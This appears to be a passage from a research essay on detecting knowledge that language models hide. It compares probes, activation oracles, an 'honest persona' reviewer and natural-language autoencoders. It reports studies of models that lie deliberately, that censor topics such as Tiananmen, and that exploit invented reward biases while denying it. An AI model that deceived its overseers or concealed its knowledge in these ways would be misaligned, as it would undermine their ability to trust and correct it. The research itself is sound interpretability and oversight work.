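| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Miscalibration explains most of the probe's advantage here. On the smallest model, the margin scores 0.387 above guessing and the probe scores 0.464 above it, so the margin achieves about 83% of the probe's gain. On the two larger models it achieves 98%. Moving the threshold, without retraining the model, raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins on zero.

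The probe still recovered some knowledge that the 4B model's answers left out, correctly classifying 63% of the 82 questions the model answered wrongly. The gap between the probe and the model's margin was larger on another task, in which the model judges a claim about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704, so the margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. On longer paths, both were close to chance.

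Villuri and colleagues found that when the 4B model wrote its own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818. The model's mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise from the text alone.

Probes may recover factual knowledge that scores based on a model's output miss. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with several such scores, including the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. The probes did better in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of fact, with an average advantage of 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Llama. A badly placed threshold can't explain the difference, because the comparison measures how well each method ranks answers.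 The amount of hidden knowledge seems to vary greatly between models and tasks, and comparing probes only with the word a model chooses isn't enough to measure it.

### Lying, suppression and simulation

Qwen3-0.6B's constant "YES" has nothing to do with what people believe. The model had this bias before its developers trained it to follow instructions. Researchers using probes may also encounter three failures closer to ARC's concern, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

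A model lies deliberately if it works out the truth but gives a different answer to serve a purpose, as when Jayabahu rewarded a model for misleading rivals. In trained suppression, developers teach a model to avoid or contradict what it has learned about certain topics, and it may do so without pursuing any goal. A human simulator conceals nothing and need not represent the truth, because its training rewarded the answers people would believe.

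The difference matters when someone asks the model to check its own answer.

| Failure | When the answer is false | Likely result of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate lying | When a falsehood serves the model's purpose | Another lie, if the purpose still applies |
| Trained suppression | On the topics the training covered | Possibly the truth, if the new question is unlike those in training |
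| Human simulation | When people would be mistaken | The same answer, because a person would stand by it |

A lie detector might also respond to an intention to mislead. That could expose a liar, but a human simulator has no such intention when it reports that the diamond is safe.

### Models trained to give an official account

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied suppression that came from developers' own training rather than from an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

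The experimenters trained linear probes on 306 pairs of conversations unrelated to the censored topics. In one pair, the assistant says that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The statement is true both times, so the labels record which instruction the assistant received, not whether its statement is true. They then chose the layer and the wording of the instructions using other data, including true and false statements and responses to ten questions on censored topics.

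They tested the probes on two models' responses to 90 more questions. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false responses it flags and the share of truthful ones it accepts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| The same model judges the response as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model says whether its last response was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
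| An uncensored model judges the response | 91.8% | 96.3% |

Asking the censored model to judge the response worked much better than the probe on the larger model and about as well on the smaller one. The probes therefore provide little evidence of knowledge that the models can't express, since information missing from one answer often appears in another.

The threshold may again explain part of the larger model's result. Its probe flagged 86% of false responses, but also 43% of truthful ones. Casademunt and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses. Sensitive topics apparently raised the probe's score even when the response was true, so a threshold suited to those topics might have worked better.

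Experimenters trained quirky models to err when "Bob" is asking. On hard questions, the model's own output with Alice's name in the prompt was more accurate than the best probe with Bob's. As with the censored models, a suitable prompt could bring out more knowledge than a probe did. The censored models are more realistic because their false answers come from a developer's actual training, whereas an artificial error may be unusually easy to detect. But the quirky models allow a cleaner test, since every question has an exact right and wrong answer. For the censored models, the experimenters had to take the facts from another language model and leave out ambiguous responses.

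Probing either kind of model does not test for human simulation. Well-informed people know what happened at Tiananmen Square, so a probe that tracked their beliefs would flag the same falsehoods as a probe that tracked the truth. Asking a model to judge its own response would also fail if the model were a human simulator, because it would approve any response that a person would approve.

### A second persona that reviews the first

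A probe outputs a single number. A reporter that answers in words could explain what it has found and respond to new questions, but it needs many example answers to learn from. If people can check those answers, ARC's original problem returns. *Split Personality Training* acknowledges in an appendix that if somebody who saw only the model's output could have written the training data, the easiest strategy is to simulate that person.

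The method adds a small set of weights that stays switched off while the model responds to a user. The developer then switches it on, and an "honest persona" reviews the response and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. To create training examples, Anthropic's model Claude writes each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encourages a fault such as flattery. Claude then writes the reviews with access to the instructions that led to each response, which an outside reviewer wouldn't have.

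This resembles ARC's proposal to let a trusted operator hack the vault's camera and then label what really happened. ARC's objection to it also applies here, since the persona could learn to simulate the better-informed reviewer.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits a list of invented biases, for example by mentioning countries' populations where they are irrelevant. The model was also trained to deny doing so.

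| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Clean responses accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama is the most informative comparison, because it could read the same responses but had never learned the invented biases. The persona beat it by 24 points, which is good evidence that the persona used knowledge the model had been trained to deny. In an empty conversation, the persona also listed some of the model's habits, such as asking German speakers for tips. The experiment tests trained suppression, which somewhat resembles lying because the model conceals what it is doing.

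It is less clear whether the persona reported what the model was thinking while the model wrote the response. The best version processed the whole conversation again with the extra weights switched on, and versions that had to use the original activations averaged only 85 to 87%. The persona may partly have reread the response and recognised habits it knew about.

Another experiment estimated how much the persona relied on outward clues. The experimenters trained a persona for Google's Gemma-3-12B on Gemma's own responses, then swapped the instructions so that they no longer matched the responses. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they repeated this with responses from a Qwen model, which Gemma could not remember producing, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of Gemma's own reasoning. The estimate assumes that both models' responses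 offer equally useful outward clues, but it suggests that the persona had learned some of each strategy.

On Qwen3-14B, the persona also generalized better than linear probes to faults absent from its training, with 90.6% accuracy against 81.0%. But it detected invented statistics very poorly when it hadn't been trained on them, perhaps because a model that makes up a figure doesn't always represent the figure as false.

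### Oracles that read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the experimenters add an activation vector $v$ from the other model to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder:

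$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the oracle's own, whatever layer it came from.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the other model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement is true, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. People can check the answers to the first two kinds, and the answers to the third come from the text itself.

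One test used models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The word never appeared in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have found it by reconstructing the prompt. As in the test of the honest persona, experimenters had trained the suppression into the model.

In other tests, an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and it closely resembles ARC's human simulator in structure, with the text in place of the video. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that text inversion can be enough to do well on such tests. They trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from activations,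 and gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama. On most of six sets of factual questions, the Llama did about as well as a predecessor of the activation oracle did by reading the activations directly.

Li and colleagues also tested whether such a reporter uses the model's knowledge or its own. They taught a model facts about invented people from invented countries, and the reporter recovered none of them from the model's activations. When they taught the facts to the reporter instead, its answers matched them 12 to 45% of the time. Some of these matches may be guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the facts can't have come from the model. Karvonen and colleagues had more success with familiar foods and sports assigned to fictional people. Their oracles recovered about 14% of such facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5.

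A reporter's own knowledge is a particular problem with censored models. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle for Qwen3 what the model was concealing. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers with the activations and seven of nine without them. The sample is tiny, but the result shows why a correct answer from an oracle isn't enough to show that it read the activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends a comparison without activations as a standard check.

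Jakkli and colleagues also ran a test that kept the text the same while changing the model's situation. They gave a model either a complete puzzle or one that lacked a necessary fact, then inserted identical words into its reasoning. An oracle that read the model's state should have reported a missing fact only for the incomplete puzzle. The oracle they tested gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 comparisons. This is close to the behaviour ARC feared, although the oracle also reported missing information in more than half of the complete puzzles, so it may simply have been unreliable.

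Oracles can have misplaced thresholds too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that one oracle usually answered "No" when asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear). Its accuracy was 50%, but the scores behind its answers had an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had found an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.60 on a similar task. Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor earlier results largely to the threshold, but a misplaced threshold can lower the AUROC only if the AUROC was calculated from the yes-or-no answers alone.

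The most effective improvement changed the training questions. Claude split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from the model's activations on the first part. The correct answers depend on what the model writes next, so training rewards the oracle less for copying a reader's guess. But it still rewards only knowledge that the model eventually puts into words.

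### Descriptions without human labels

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, whose main stage of training doesn't use human-checked answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward. Entrants in ARC's 2022 contest had suggested rewarding a reporter in much the same way, and ARC had objected that the reporter could pass on information in a code.

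Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that its answers leave out. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. Its activations therefore contained information that it failed to use when answering from the text, although nobody had trained it to hide the answer. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a good reader can answer these questions without the descriptions.

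Another test came closer to separating a simulated opinion from an honest mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed its mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to determine whether it had, using a description of the activations. Performance improved early in training but not afterwards, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have answered under other conditions.

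Rewarding reconstruction also allows text inversion, because repeating the original text can be a good way to describe an activation. With longer training, reconstructions kept improving, but descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or a method of solving a math problem.

The descriptions contain many false claims, so Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a language-model judge could verify. This brings back labels based on what an observer can check. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but using it only briefly at the end made the checkable claims considerably more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. The judge could verify claims only against the text, though, so the improvement may not extend to cases where the text would mislead a reader.
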